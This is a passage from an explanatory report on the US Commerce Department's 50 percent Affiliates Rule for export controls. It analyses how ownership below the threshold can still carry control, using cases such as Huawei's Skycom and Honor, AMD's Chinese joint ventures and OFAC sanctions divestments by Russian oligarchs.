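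Several of SMIC's stakes are also close to 50 percent. At the end of 2025 it held 55.05 percent of its Shenzhen subsidiary, 54.04 percent of SMBC and exactly 51 percent of SMNC. Selling slightly more than one percentage point of SMNC would take its stake below 50 percent. It held only 40.06 percent of SMSC, which it still counts as a subsidiary in its accounts. These percentages matter only for companies that BIS has not listed by name, since a company with its own listing remains restricted regardless of its parent's stake.

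### Strict liability

BIS can penalise a seller even for an honest mistake about a customer's owners, which lawyers call strict liability. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* explains that strict liability applies because the rule extends BIS's lists of restricted buyers. List-based restrictions apply because of who the buyer is, while some other export restrictions apply only if the seller knows about a forbidden use.

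An exporter's knowledge still affects the size of the penalty. Davis Polk warns that an exporter that ignores Red Flag 29 and turns out to have sold to a covered company could face a heavier penalty, because BIS would treat it as having known. An exporter that checked carefully but was misled by a false register would be in a better position, though still liable.

The rules give sellers some incentive not to ask about ownership. A seller that asks and gets an incomplete answer triggers Red Flag 29 and has to stop, while one that never asks avoids the red flag and commits no ownership violation if listed parties turn out to own only 30 percent of the customer. The seller that didn't ask is still liable if the true figure is 50 percent or more, but this discourages deliberate ignorance only to the extent that BIS is likely to discover the figure. BIS tells exporters that they have "an affirmative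 responsibility to know the ownership" of foreign companies in a transaction, but it also allows them to concentrate their checks on riskier customers.

Banks' obligations are less clear. Davis Polk points out that a bank processing a payment may know little about the foreign buyer and nothing about its owners. OFAC does not expect a bank that only passes on a payment to research the ownership of parties who aren't its customers, unless the bank has reason to suspect a problem. BIS had not said whether the same would apply under the Affiliates Rule.

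### Companies the rule leaves out

The rule applies only downwards, from a listed owner to the companies it owns. Kharon explains that a listed subsidiary does not bring its unlisted parent under the rule. Sister companies can therefore also fall outside it. If an unlisted holding company wholly owns both a listed chip designer and an unlisted trading firm, no listed company owns any share of the trading firm. BIS advises caution with the parents of listed companies but does not require a licence for that reason alone.

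Control without ownership doesn't count toward the 50 percent threshold. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) reports BIS's answer that the rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control". If a listed company appoints most of a customer's directors but holds 45 percent of the customer's shares, this is a red flag for the exporter but doesn't trigger a licence requirement.

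The rule applies only to foreign companies, so it places no new restrictions on an American subsidiary of a listed Chinese company. It also does not cover companies whose owners appear only on the Unverified List, which names parties that BIS has been unable to check, or subsidiaries of people under orders denying them export privileges. BIS has a separate procedure for extending those orders to related parties. Ownership by a military organisation that BIS has not listed by name does not trigger the rule, although the subsidiary may itself count as a military end user.

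A foreign branch is legally part of the listed company, but before the Affiliates Rule most listings applied only in the country named in the entry. BIS gives the example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia. Under the older approach, a seller needed a licence to supply that office only if BIS had also listed the office or the seller had information that the goods were for the Chinese company. The Affiliates Rule extended listings to branches in every foreign country. ArentFox Schiff observed that this change appeared in an explanatory table in the notice and was hard to find in the regulations. The suspension reversed the rule's changes, so the narrower treatment of foreign branches appears to be back in force.

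A covered company can also request an exemption by applying to have its listed owner's entry changed. The End-User Review Committee can exempt either that company or all of the owner's affiliates. It considers whether the affiliate poses a significant risk of diverting goods to the listed owner, and it must approve an exemption unanimously because the exemption modifies an entry. BIS grants no automatic exemption to hospitals or medical centres, according to ArentFox Schiff.

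BIS issued a temporary general licence with the rule. It let sellers continue supplying a covered joint venture in most countries if one partner was headquartered in the United States or a close ally and was not itself covered. It also allowed shipments to covered companies within allied countries.

### BIS's estimate of extra licence applications

BIS expected the rule to generate 170 additional licence applications a year from the Entity List, 30 from the Military End-User List, 55 from owners under Treasury sanctions and five from the footnotes on foreign-made goods. These add up to 260, but BIS gave a total of 245 and does not explain the difference. Leaving out the five for foreign-made goods and subtracting the ten applications that BIS expected the temporary general licence to save in the first year would give 245. BIS also expected 35 requests a year for exemptions.

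BIS's standard estimate is 29.4 minutes for a licence application and 15 hours for a request to change a listing, or about 120 hours a year for all 245 applications and 525 hours for the 35 requests. Most of the work the rule creates is in tracing the owners of customers who turn out not to need a licence. BIS acknowledged that this would take more time than checking names against a list, but did not estimate how much.

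## How a company can be controlled from below the threshold

A company on the Entity List can take a subsidiary out of the Affiliates Rule by transferring just over half of it, without necessarily giving up control. Suppose a listed Chinese machinery maker wholly owns a factory company. It transfers 51 percent to an investment firm, Harbour, and keeps 49 percent. If no other restricted party owns any shares, restricted parties now own only 49 percent of the factory company, so the rule does not cover it.

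In China, even an ordinary 49 percent stake gives its owner a veto over major decisions. Under the Company Law as revised in 2023, a limited liability company needs two thirds of the votes to change its articles or capital, merge or dissolve, so the machinery maker can block any of these with its 49 percent. Harbour can pass ordinary resolutions with its 51 percent, but only if votes are proportional to capital. The articles can allocate votes differently, and the shareholders can unanimously agree to divide the profits differently. One owner can therefore lawfully have 49 percent of the capital but most of the votes and profits.

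### Three explanations for one share register

The split between Harbour and the machinery maker could have come about in three ways, all of which would look the same to a seller checking the share register.

Harbour may have made a real purchase, in which case it paid a fair price with its own money, keeps its share of the profits and chooses managers who answer to it. Such a sale is lawful, and the factory company is outside the ownership test because it has a new majority owner. The machinery maker's remaining 49 percent is still a red flag, so a seller should check that the goods are not going to the machinery maker.

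Harbour may instead be a nominee owner. It holds the 51 percent in its own name, but the machinery maker supplied the money, receives the dividends and tells Harbour how to vote. The machinery maker then arguably still owns the whole factory company, and the main problem for BIS is proving it. Since the machinery maker openly holds 49 percent, BIS would only have to prove that Harbour holds one percentage point on the machinery maker's behalf to bring the total to 50.

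Harbour may also be a real co-owner that lets the machinery maker run the factory company. A local government fund, for example, may want jobs and a return on its money but not want to pick the managers. In that case nobody has hidden anything, and the factory company falls outside the ownership test even if the machinery maker runs it completely.

Bank records, dividend payments, shareholder votes and any side agreements would show which explanation is right. Most of these are private, and an American exporter has no power to demand them.

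### Whether BIS counts a nominee's shares

BIS has not directly said whether a stake held through a nominee counts as ownership. The Affiliates Rule covers companies that listed companies own "directly or indirectly", but it does not define ownership or mention nominees or beneficial owners. In the Federal Register notice, BIS said it was making sellers resolve unknown percentages partly because it was concerned about listed companies "obfuscating their ownership stakes" in their affiliates to evade the restrictions. A company can only obscure a stake that it still has, so BIS evidently counts hidden stakes as ownership. The May 2025 chip guidance that Kharon cites does not settle the matter, because it covers warning signs and not how to count shares.

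A company accused of breaking the Affiliates Rule could still argue that the owner of a share is whoever holds legal title to it, because BIS has no equivalent to the broad wording in sanctions regulations. OFAC freezes any property in which a sanctioned person has an interest, and those regulations define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". A secret right to dividends easily fits that definition. BIS adapted its guidelines from those OFAC issued in 2014, but removed references that made sense only for sanctions, on the ground that export rules are not focused on property.

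BIS would probably win a case in which the listed company supplied both the money and the instructions, because excluding secret holdings from "indirect" ownership would defeat the purpose BIS gave for the rule. But courts have had little chance to decide this, since the rule was in force for only 42 days.

It is less clear how the rule treats arrangements short of a full nominee holding, partly because American agencies define "beneficial owner" differently. The Securities and Exchange Commission, in its disclosure rules for large stakes in publicly traded companies, counts anyone with power to vote or sell the shares, including someone entitled to acquire them within 60 days. The Treasury's anti-money-laundering rules count individuals who own 25 percent of a company or exercise substantial control over it. BIS adopted neither definition, but companies still took the rule to require a deep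 search. The US-China Business Council (2025) told BIS that its members had suspended transactions while they tried to verify "multi-tier beneficial ownership" in places without reliable data.

### Nominee shareholding in Chinese law

Chinese courts generally enforce nominee agreements. The main rules are in the Supreme People's Court's third interpretation of the Company Law, issued in 2011 and last amended in 2020. They apply to limited liability companies, the form that most private Chinese firms take. If one person provides the capital and another agrees to appear as the shareholder, their contract is valid unless there is a general ground for voiding it, such as a breach of mandatory law. The person who provided the capital can claim the returns from the nominee, and the nominee cannot defeat the claim by citing their status as the registered shareholder.

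The investor does not become a shareholder, however, and can require the company to register its name only if more than half of the other shareholders consent. Until then, outsiders can usually rely on the register. If the nominee sells the shares to a buyer who pays a reasonable price and does not know about the arrangement, the buyer can keep them, and the investor has to seek compensation from the nominee.

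In a dispute over the Affiliates Rule, BIS could point to the machinery maker's enforceable right to the returns on Harbour's 51 percent. The machinery maker could reply that under Chinese law Harbour is the shareholder and the machinery maker has only a contractual claim against it.

Chinese law voids some nominee agreements. The 2023 Company Law bars people from holding shares in a listed company on someone else's behalf in violation of laws or administrative regulations. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court refused to enforce an agreement to hold shares in an insurer because it broke the insurance regulator's rules and harmed the public interest. None of these rules voids an agreement for hiding an owner from a foreign export-control agency.

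The legal risks give a listed company good reason to choose a nominee it trusts, such as an employee, a manager's relative or a firm it already works with. This helps investigators, who may not be able to see the nominee agreement but can often find the personal connections in company filings.

Since November 2024, China has required most companies to report their beneficial owners to the authorities, meaning the individuals who ultimately hold at least 25 percent of the shares, profits or votes, or who exercise actual control in some other way. Chinese government bodies and financial institutions checking their customers can consult the filings, but the public cannot. The Chinese authorities may therefore know who owns or controls Harbour when neither BIS nor the American seller can find out.

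### Huawei and Skycom

The best-documented allegation of a sham share sale involves Huawei and Skycom, a Hong Kong company that did business in Iran. The case concerns sanctions and bank fraud, and the events happened years before BIS listed Huawei in 2019.

Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department in September 2021, in which she accepted the accuracy of a statement of facts. According to that statement, a Huawei subsidiary held Skycom's shares until November 2007, when it transferred them to another company that Huawei controlled. Meng sat on Skycom's board from February 2008 to April 2009.

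In 2013, after Reuters had reported on links between Huawei and Skycom, Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, met an executive of a bank widely identified as HSBC. She told the executive that Huawei had once held shares in Skycom but had sold them all, and described Skycom as a business partner. In her 2021 deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department, she accepted that this was untrue. Huawei had sold the shares to a company it controlled, it still controlled Skycom, and Skycom's employees were Huawei's.

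Meng pleaded not guilty, and the court dismissed the charges against her in December 2022 under her agreement. Huawei, which was not a party to the agreement, has also pleaded not guilty. Its lawyers argued in a 2024 filing that prosecutors had picked a target and then looked for a crime. In July 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the Skycom charges, leaving them for a jury. This account rests on Meng's agreement, not on a verdict against Huawei.

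Whether an ownership test would cover a company transferred this way depends on who owns the buyer. If the listed seller owns at least half of the buyer, the test covers the buyer and therefore the company it bought. If the seller only controls the buyer, perhaps because friendly individuals hold the buyer's shares, the test covers the company only if BIS can show that those individuals are nominees. Meng's admission came almost 14 years after the Skycom transfer, and only after a criminal investigation and an international arrest, while an exporter checking a new customer has far fewer resources than the investigators had.

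### A British businessman's share transfers

The Affiliates Rule counts shares owned by listed individuals as well as listed companies, and individuals can transfer shares to family and friends. Kharon traced a series of such transfers by Graham Avery, a British aviation entrepreneur. BIS listed Avery and his company PremiAir Aerospace in September 2020 for alleged involvement in a scheme to obtain Bell 412 helicopters for an Iranian military user. Avery denied any knowledge of such a scheme.

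Avery made the first transfer in February 2020, before the listing, when he passed a company called GMCL 2000 to the finance director of another aviation firm, which he still majority-owns. Six days earlier, he had filed a civil claim over money and a helicopter that the United States had seized in connection with the alleged scheme. Between 2022 and 2024, after the listing, he transferred three more companies to a woman whom social media posts identify as his daughter, and a fourth to a company she wholly owns.

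On 1 October 2025, two days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, Avery gave up full ownership of The Pine Estate Management. The same woman and another close associate now hold half each, which leaves Avery with no listed share. The rule would therefore not cover the company unless either new owner is restricted or holds shares for Avery.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Avery was responding to the rule. Parents often pass businesses to their children, and Avery had been making similar transfers for years. Kharon does not report that The Pine Estate Management bought American goods, or that the new owners hold the shares on Avery's behalf. Avery also kept an interest in more than a dozen other companies, which would be odd for someone trying to escape the rule altogether. Kharon's narrower conclusion, that a former owner's influence may outlast the formal transfer, is reasonable.

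If public records show that a listed person owned a customer until days after a new restriction, an exporter can ask who now makes the customer's decisions and whether its orders have changed. Mike Huneke and Brent Carlson, who host the Compliance Podcast Network's export-control podcast *Red Flags Rising*, pointed out that the risk of enforcement would rise if the government compared trade from before and after the Affiliates Rule. They warned companies not to treat "entity-shifting", moving business from one company to another, as an acceptable response to the rule.

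### Honor

Huawei's sale of Honor, its budget smartphone brand, was far larger and more public. By 2020, US restrictions had cut Huawei off from many of the chips it needed for its phones. On 17 November 2020, Huawei announced it was selling all of Honor's business assets to a new company, Shenzhen Zhixin New Information Technology. More than 30 of Honor's agents and dealers and a company owned by the Shenzhen city government backed the purchase.

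Huawei said that it would hold no shares in the new Honor and take no part in its management or decisions. The buyers said the deal was meant to save Honor's supply chain and the businesses that depended on it. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told departing staff to make a clean break and compete with their old employer. Within months Honor had agreements with several major chip suppliers, including the American company Qualcomm.

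In August 2021, 14 Republican members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to put Honor on the Entity List, arguing that Huawei had sold it to get around export controls. The Washington Post reported the following month that staff at the Defense and Energy departments favoured a listing, while those at Commerce and State opposed it. BIS had still not listed Honor when it issued the Affiliates Rule in 2025.

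Huawei answered only part of the critics' point. Huawei and the buyers both presented the sale as a response to the loss of supplies, so its open purpose was to avoid the effect of the restrictions. That purpose does not make a real sale unlawful, because a company that sells a business it can no longer run has given it up, and any chips the business then buys are for the new owners. The sale would be a sham only if Huawei kept a hidden stake or continued to direct Honor. The city government's involvement and Honor's former ties to Huawei are reasons to ask whether Huawei did either, but they are not evidence that it did.

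If Huawei's account is true, listed parties own none of the company and the 50 percent rule does not cover it, but BIS cannot use the rule to determine whether the account is true.

### Ways to separate control from shares

A listed company may also control a business in which it openly holds a minority stake, or none at all. Most arrangements that allow this have ordinary commercial uses, so finding one does not show an attempt to avoid export controls.

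In a voting agreement, shareholders promise to vote together or to follow one member of the group. If Harbour agreed to follow the machinery maker, the machinery maker would control all the votes with 49 percent of the capital. Contracts can also give a company control of a business in which it owns no shares. Many Chinese internet companies that trade on foreign stock exchanges control their operating businesses in China this way, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in those industries. They describe the contracts in detail in their stock exchange filings, but private companies have no such duty to publish theirs.

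In an investment fund organised as a partnership, the general partner makes the decisions, while the limited partners provide most of the money and stay out of management. Jack Ma controlled more than half the votes in the Chinese payments company Ant Group until January 2023, largely through partnerships run by a company in which he held 34 percent, though his economic interest was much smaller. When Ant announced a reorganisation of its voting rights, it put his remaining share of the votes at about 6.2 percent. An ownership test that ignored general partners would have missed most of his earlier influence. BIS faces the same problem with the Wise Road funds that hold most of Tsinghua Unigroup's parent company.

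The right to appoint directors can matter more than the size of a stake. In 2021 a company backed by Chinese state bodies took 1 percent of an important Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and one of the subsidiary's three board seats. One director can't outvote the other two, so the board seat by itself gave the state influence and information but not control.

The same people can also run two companies that share no listed owner. Kharon describes the case of Beijing E-Science, a laboratory equipment supplier that BIS listed in July 2021 along with its manager, Wingel Zhang. BIS did not list Minxian Kong, the company's chairman and indirect majority owner. A week after the listing, Kong set up Microblox Technology at the same Beijing address and in a similar line of business. Kong owns all of Microblox, and Zhang is its supervisor, an oversight post in Chinese companies. On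 these facts, the ownership test does not cover Microblox, because no listed person or company owns any of it. Kharon found that a German firm announced a distribution agreement with Microblox in 2024, but found no evidence that goods went on to E-Science.

A buy-back option gives a seller the right to recover its shares later, perhaps at a fixed price. The buyer owns the shares in the meantime, but it has less reason to act independently if the seller can take them back, and less to gain from increasing their value if the price is already set. Startup investors often have similar rights to sell their shares back to the founders, so an option's terms, including its price, matter more than its existence.

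A company may also depend on one customer or lender. A factory that sells all its output to a listed company may follow that company's instructions without any agreement requiring it to. According to Bloomberg, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned its members in 2023 that Huawei was building a network of chip plants under other companies' names. The association estimated state support for Huawei's chipmaking at $30 billion. If the warning is correct, Huawei's technical help and its role as a future customer would not count towards the 50 percent threshold.

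State funds often co-own Chinese chip companies, and their role is especially hard to interpret. A fund may exercise its rights independently, or it may support a listed company because both are following the same industrial policy. Either way, its shares count toward the 50 percent threshold only if the fund itself is restricted. If YMTC completes the sale of 39 percent of Wuhan Xinxin to a local state investor, that stake will no longer count, no matter who runs the business.

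International accounting standards require a company to treat a business it controls as a subsidiary, even if it doesn't own a majority of the shares, as SMIC does with SMSC. Exporters can therefore sometimes use a company's public annual report to identify control that the ownership test doesn't cover.

The table applies these arrangements to the factory company. Except in the first two rows, it assumes that Harbour really owns its 51 percent and is not restricted.

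| Arrangement | What the register shows | Does the ownership test count it? | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sale of 51% | Machinery maker 49%, Harbour 51% | No, only the 49% counts | Red-flag checks on the remaining stake; a listing by name |
| Nominee holding | The same | Arguably yes, if BIS can prove whose shares they are | Payment and dividend records; the ban on fronts |
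| Voting agreement | The same; the agreement may be private | No | Red-flag checks; stock exchange or accounting disclosures |
| Fund run by a listed general partner | The fund holds 51% | Probably only if listed companies own at least half of the fund | Fund filings that name the general partner |
| Power to appoint directors | Shareholders, and usually the directors' names | No | Overlapping directors, which BIS treats as a red flag |
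| Buy-back option | Usually only the current holders | Probably not until the seller takes the shares back | The sale contract; signs that the sale was a sham |
| Dependence on a listed customer or lender | Nothing, unless the register records a pledge of shares | No | End-use checks; a listing by name |
| State fund as co-owner | The fund holds 51% | No, unless the fund is restricted | Red-flag checks; a listing by name |

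For advanced AI chips, sellers would need a licence in every row, because the factory company is in China. Ownership matters more when the buyer is outside China. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is located, and a nominee can hide a Chinese parent just as it can hide a listed owner.

### AMD's 51 percent

A majority owner may say openly that it does not control a company. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD formed two joint ventures with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment Company (THATIC), a Chinese firm, and licensed its processor technology to the ventures for $293 million plus royalties. AMD owned 51 percent of the first, Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology, and 30 percent of the second, Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design. THATIC owned the rest of each.

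In its annual reports, AMD told investors that it did not have unilateral authority over either venture's product development, manufacturing or sales. It therefore left both ventures out of its consolidated accounts, even though it owned 51 percent of the first. THATIC did not necessarily control the first venture alone, since the two partners may have had to agree on major decisions. A 51 percent stake can therefore reveal little about who makes those decisions.

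The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2019 that the complex structure had helped AMD transfer advanced technology to Chinese partners with military ties. AMD disputed the report, saying it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments and other agencies since 2015, before it formed the ventures, and had received no objections. It added that the technology it licensed was not restricted at the time and performed less well than other processors already on the market.

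That same month BIS put THATIC and both joint ventures on the Entity List by name. If BIS had listed only THATIC, the Affiliates Rule would cover the second venture, in which THATIC held 70 percent. It would not cover the first, in which THATIC held 49 percent, unless another restricted owner held at least 1 percent.

AMD also differed from a friendly buyer in that it was a large American company with its own commercial interests and had joined the ventures from the start. BIS listed the ventures because it was concerned about Chinese supercomputers for military use, and that concern remained regardless of who the majority owner was.

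### The ban on agents, fronts and shells

Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Berman and Chen that "in practice 1 percent can mean de facto control". Goodrich argued that a 50 percent threshold lets Chinese companies restructure quickly and escape the rule. Goodrich is right that the size of a stake is a poor guide to control, because the control comes from the contracts, appointments or personal ties that accompany the stake. For the same reason, lowering the threshold would reach only controllers with a visible stake.

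Restructuring a company's ownership does not make a sale to a listed company lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's warning about agents, fronts and shells applies whoever owns them. It rests partly on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to sell, finance, transport, store or otherwise deal with a controlled item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. Neither this prohibition nor the separate rule against causing, aiding or abetting a violation contains an ownership percentage.

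Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Huneke and Carlson of the Compliance Podcast Network consider this definition central to export enforcement. They argue that the real dangers for companies lie just outside the Affiliates Rule, where an exporter may wrongly assume that 49 percent ownership is safe.

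Troutman Pepper Locke's *Dissecting the Nuances of BIS's New Affiliates Rule* (2025) also calls it "highly misleading" of BIS to have said that the old lists completely excluded companies they did not name. Many companies, including the firm's clients, had already faced civil or criminal investigations for dealing with unlisted affiliates.

The case against Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, shows that enforcement does not depend on ownership. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese customer, Central South CAD Center. According to the Justice Department, this was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed in February 2015. A few months after that listing, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the customer's cover name in English and to write the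 university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Prosecutors did not have to show that the university owned shares in any company, though they had unusually good evidence of what Cadence's staff knew.

The reply to Goodrich is therefore strong where goods pass through a company to a listed party, but much weaker where the controlled company keeps them. Suppose Harbour is a real co-owner and the machinery maker runs the factory company with its 49 percent stake. If the factory company buys American machine tools and uses them in its own workshop, it is the real buyer and user rather than a front, and the ownership test does not cover it either. The machinery maker can then benefit from everything the tools produce, through profits or contracts to buy the output, without any American supplier breaking the rules.

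Under the Affiliates Rule, BIS only has to show that listed companies own at least half of a buyer that received restricted goods without a licence, even if the buyer used the goods itself. To prove that a company is a front, BIS has to connect a particular transaction to a listed party. If that party was the real purchaser or user, the seller may be liable even if it did not know this, but General Prohibition 10 and the heavier penalties require knowledge.

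Sellers' caution could narrow the gap in practice. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Berman and Chen that the Affiliates Rule might have a substantial chilling effect beyond the companies it covers. An exporter that sees that a listed company owns 49 percent of a buyer may decide that the sale is not worth the legal risk. Such caution would frustrate a listed company that had restructured to stay just below the threshold, but businesses with honest owners would also lose some of their suppliers.

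BIS can still restrict a particular company by naming it, as it did with AMD's joint ventures. It can consider control, shared managers and supply relationships when deciding whether to name a company.

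## What happened under the Treasury's 50 percent rule

When BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, the California trade lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens said that companies it covered might restructure, as OFAC's targets had done, and that "the game of whack-a-mole will continue", according to GDN Online. OFAC has applied its own 50 percent rule since at least 2008, and sanctioned owners have indeed cut their stakes to just below half, sometimes within days. But only some of the cases fit his description of whack-a-mole, because OFAC licensed or negotiated some of the largest sales and stopped others with powers that BIS does not have.

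### The rule of 2008 and the change of 2014

When OFAC puts someone on its main sanctions list, Americans must freeze, or block, any of that person's property they hold and stop doing business with them. In 2008 OFAC announced that the same restrictions applied automatically to any company in which a blocked person owned at least 50 percent, according to the law firm Akin Gump's 2014 note to clients, *New Sanctions Guidance Increases Due Diligence Burden on Companies*.

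At first, OFAC did not add different owners' stakes together. According to White & Case's *OFAC issues revised guidance on aggregation of ownership interests*, OFAC had informally advised that a company was not blocked if several blocked persons owned it but none of them held half. Two sanctioned partners with 49 percent each could therefore own 98 percent of a company without it being blocked. OFAC closed this gap on 13 August 2014 with its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property*, which introduced the practice of combining blocked owners' stakes that BIS later copied.

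OFAC still looked only at ownership. It did not treat a company as blocked just because a blocked person controlled it in some other way, though it advised caution with such companies and said it might sanction them later. A few programmes, such as those on Cuba and Sudan, had broader rules. Davis Polk's *OFAC guidance on sham transactions erodes Fifty Percent Rule* says OFAC deliberately limited the rule to ownership because it preferred a rule that companies could easily apply over one that reached as far as possible.

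A company that is under sanctions only because of its owner stops being subject to them once the owner's stake drops below half. If OFAC has also named the company, it stays under sanctions even after the owner sells shares, until it persuades OFAC to remove it from the list.

### Sales that OFAC accepted

On 6 April 2018 OFAC sanctioned seven Russian oligarchs and 12 companies they owned or controlled. One of the seven, Viktor Vekselberg, held about 63 percent of the Swiss pump maker Sulzer through his holding company Renova, according to Swissinfo's *Sulzer ‘free from US sanctions’ after share buyback*. Two days later, Sulzer agreed to buy back five million shares from Renova, which brought Renova's stake down to 48.83 percent. Sulzer (2018) said it would pay only after lawyers confirmed that the payment did not itself risk sanctions. OFAC licensed the transfer on 11 April, and Sulzer announced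 that it was no longer blocked, as Turbomachinery Magazine reported in *Change in ownership structure will help boost business, says Sulzer Turbo Services*.

The 48.83 percent is a share of all Sulzer's stock, including the 15.24 percent that Sulzer itself held after the deal. Renova still owned well over half of the rest:

*48.83 ÷ (100 − 15.24) = 0.576*

Renova fell below the 50 percent threshold by selling five million shares back to the company that issued them. A company cannot normally vote its own shares, so Renova may have kept a majority of the usable votes unless it agreed to a limit.

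Vekselberg also reduced a stake that was already below the 50 percent threshold. In May 2018 his holding in the engineering firm Oerlikon fell from 43 to 19.9 percent after a deal with minority shareholders and managers of his own group, as Revill and Hirt (2018) reported in *Sanctioned Russian oligarch Vekselberg cuts Swiss stakes*. The threshold cannot explain that sale, but nervousness among banks and customers might.

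The closest precedent for the Affiliates Rule involves COSCO, a Chinese state shipping group. In September 2019 OFAC sanctioned one of its subsidiaries, COSCO Shipping Tanker (Dalian), over Iran. The subsidiary owned half of China LNG Shipping, which owned half of a gas-tanker venture, so OFAC's rule covered both, according to Willkie's *Company changes ownership structure in response to US Iran-related sanctions* (2019). Weeks later, on 22 October, the venture's other partner, Teekay, announced that COSCO Shipping Energy Transportation had completed an ownership restructuring on arm's-length terms and that China LNG Shipping was no longer blocked (Teekay 2019). OFAC's rule covers companies owned by a sanctioned company but not its parent or sister companies, so moving the stake to an unsanctioned sister company would have been enough to lift the block.

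En+ Group had a harder task because OFAC had sanctioned it by name. En+ controlled Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer, and OFAC sanctioned both companies in April 2018 along with their main owner, Oleg Deripaska. Aluminium prices rose sharply, and Rusal's subsidiaries in Ireland, Jamaica and elsewhere faced closure until OFAC granted exemptions. After eight months of negotiation, the U.S. Treasury (2018) set out the terms in a December letter to Congress.

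Deripaska's stake in En+ would fall from about 70 percent to 44.95 percent and could never rise again. VTB, a Russian state-owned bank, would take shares that Deripaska's companies had pledged as collateral. The commodities trader Glencore would swap its Rusal shares for shares in En+, and Deripaska would donate another block of shares to a charitable foundation. He would receive no cash from these transactions, and future dividends would go into a blocked account.

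Most of the other terms dealt with control:

- Deripaska could vote no more than 35 percent of the shares. A trust would vote the remainder in line with the majority of the other shareholders.
- Independent parties would vote VTB's new shares, and those of shareholders in whom OFAC found family or professional ties to Deripaska.
- Eight of the 12 directors would be independent, and OFAC vetted the whole proposed board. Deripaska could nominate up to four.
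- En+ would certify its compliance every month and send OFAC its board minutes. OFAC could put the companies back on the list if they broke the agreement.

OFAC removed En+ from the list on 27 January 2019. BOFIT (2019), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, pointed out that the sale had little effect on the companies' ties to the Russian government, since VTB was one of the new owners. OFAC had aimed only to separate the companies from Deripaska, and formally the terms did that thoroughly. The objection would be more serious under the Affiliates Rule if the buyer were a Chinese state fund with the same aims as the seller, which might be the case in YMTC's sale of Wuhan Xinxin.

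### Transfers that did not work

In January 2025 the United States sanctioned NIS, Serbia's main oil company, and gave its Russian owner, Gazprom Neft, 45 days to exit. Gazprom Neft owned exactly 50 percent. On 26 February, the day before the sanctions were due to take effect, Interfax reported in *Gazprom Neft transfers 5.15% of shares in Serbian NIS to Gazprom* (2025) that Gazprom Neft had transferred 5.15 percent to its parent company, Gazprom. That left Gazprom Neft with 44.85 percent and Gazprom with 11.3 percent. Reuters' *Gazprom Neft Shifts NIS Stake to Gazprom Amid U.S. Sanctions Pressure* describes the move as an attempt to ward off the sanctions. Interfax's *Ownership of 11.3% stake in Serbia's NIS transferred* (2025) reports that in September Gazprom transferred its shares, without payment, to Intelligence, a company that another Gazprom firm manages.

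OFAC postponed the sanctions on NIS several times but let them take effect on 9 October 2025, as the Polish think tank OSW notes in *MOL moves towards acquiring Russian stakes in Serbia's NIS* (2026). Gazprom Neft's 44.85 percent is almost the same as the 44.95 percent that OFAC let Deripaska keep in En+, so the size of the stake cannot explain the different results. A likelier explanation is where the other shares went, since Gazprom and its affiliates together still held 56.15 percent of NIS and Washington wanted both Gazprom and Gazprom Neft out. In January 2026 Gazprom Neft agreed in outline to sell the whole Russian stake to the Hungarian oil company MOL. Talks were continuing in June, according to IENE's *Russia's Gazprom Neft Says Talks on Serbia's NIS Sale Need Time* (2026).

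Deripaska's second restructuring was much less open than the first. According to the U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Exposes Attempted Sanctions Evasion Scheme Connected to Russian Oligarch* (2024), in June 2023 Deripaska and Dmitrii Beloglazov, owner of the Russian financial firm Titul, planned a sale of Deripaska's frozen shares in a European company. Within weeks Titul had a new subsidiary, Iliadis. In early 2024 Iliadis bought Rasperia, which held the shares, worth more than $1.5 billion. Business Standard links the case to the Austrian builder Strabag, in which Raiffeisen Bank International had wanted to buy a stake.

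OFAC sanctioned Beloglazov and all three companies on 14 May 2024. It listed Beloglazov, Titul and Iliadis for working in Russia's financial sector, and Rasperia for its connection to Iliadis. The Treasury called the sale a "supposed divestment", but these legal grounds did not depend on Deripaska still owning anything, so the sanctions would have frozen the shares even if the sale had been real.

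Vladimir Potanin, a metals billionaire whom the United States sanctioned in December 2022, transferred a Cypriot company, Sentimare, to four foundations in Liechtenstein. Each of his four young children was the sole beneficiary of one foundation. OFAC concluded that Potanin still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through American banks. In June 2024 the United States sanctioned Sentimare and the foundations by name, on the ground that Potanin controlled them.

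Fisher-Owens's comparison to whack-a-mole fits the Rasperia and Sentimare cases well. In each case the owner found a new holder for the shares, and OFAC had to identify that holder and add it to the list.

### Heritage Trust and GVA Capital

Suleiman Kerimov, another of the oligarchs OFAC sanctioned in April 2018, already held his American assets through Heritage Trust, set up in Delaware in July 2017, so he did not need to restructure afterwards. Definition Services, in the British Virgin Islands, sat below the trust, and Prosperity Investments, in Guernsey, sat below Definition Services. Prosperity had put $20 million into a vehicle run by GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, to buy shares in an American company.

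A month after the sanctions, GVA's lawyers advised that Prosperity was not blocked, because no sanctioned person nominally owned 50 percent of it. OFAC says this was wrong, because Kerimov kept an interest in Prosperity through the trust. The lawyers also warned GVA that no sale of the shares could involve Kerimov, even indirectly.

In April 2021, OFAC learned of an upcoming transfer of the American company's shares. It traced the shares through a chain of owners to Heritage Trust and blocked the trust in June 2022, four years after sanctioning Kerimov. By then the trust held about $1.3 billion and was about to move all of it out of the country.

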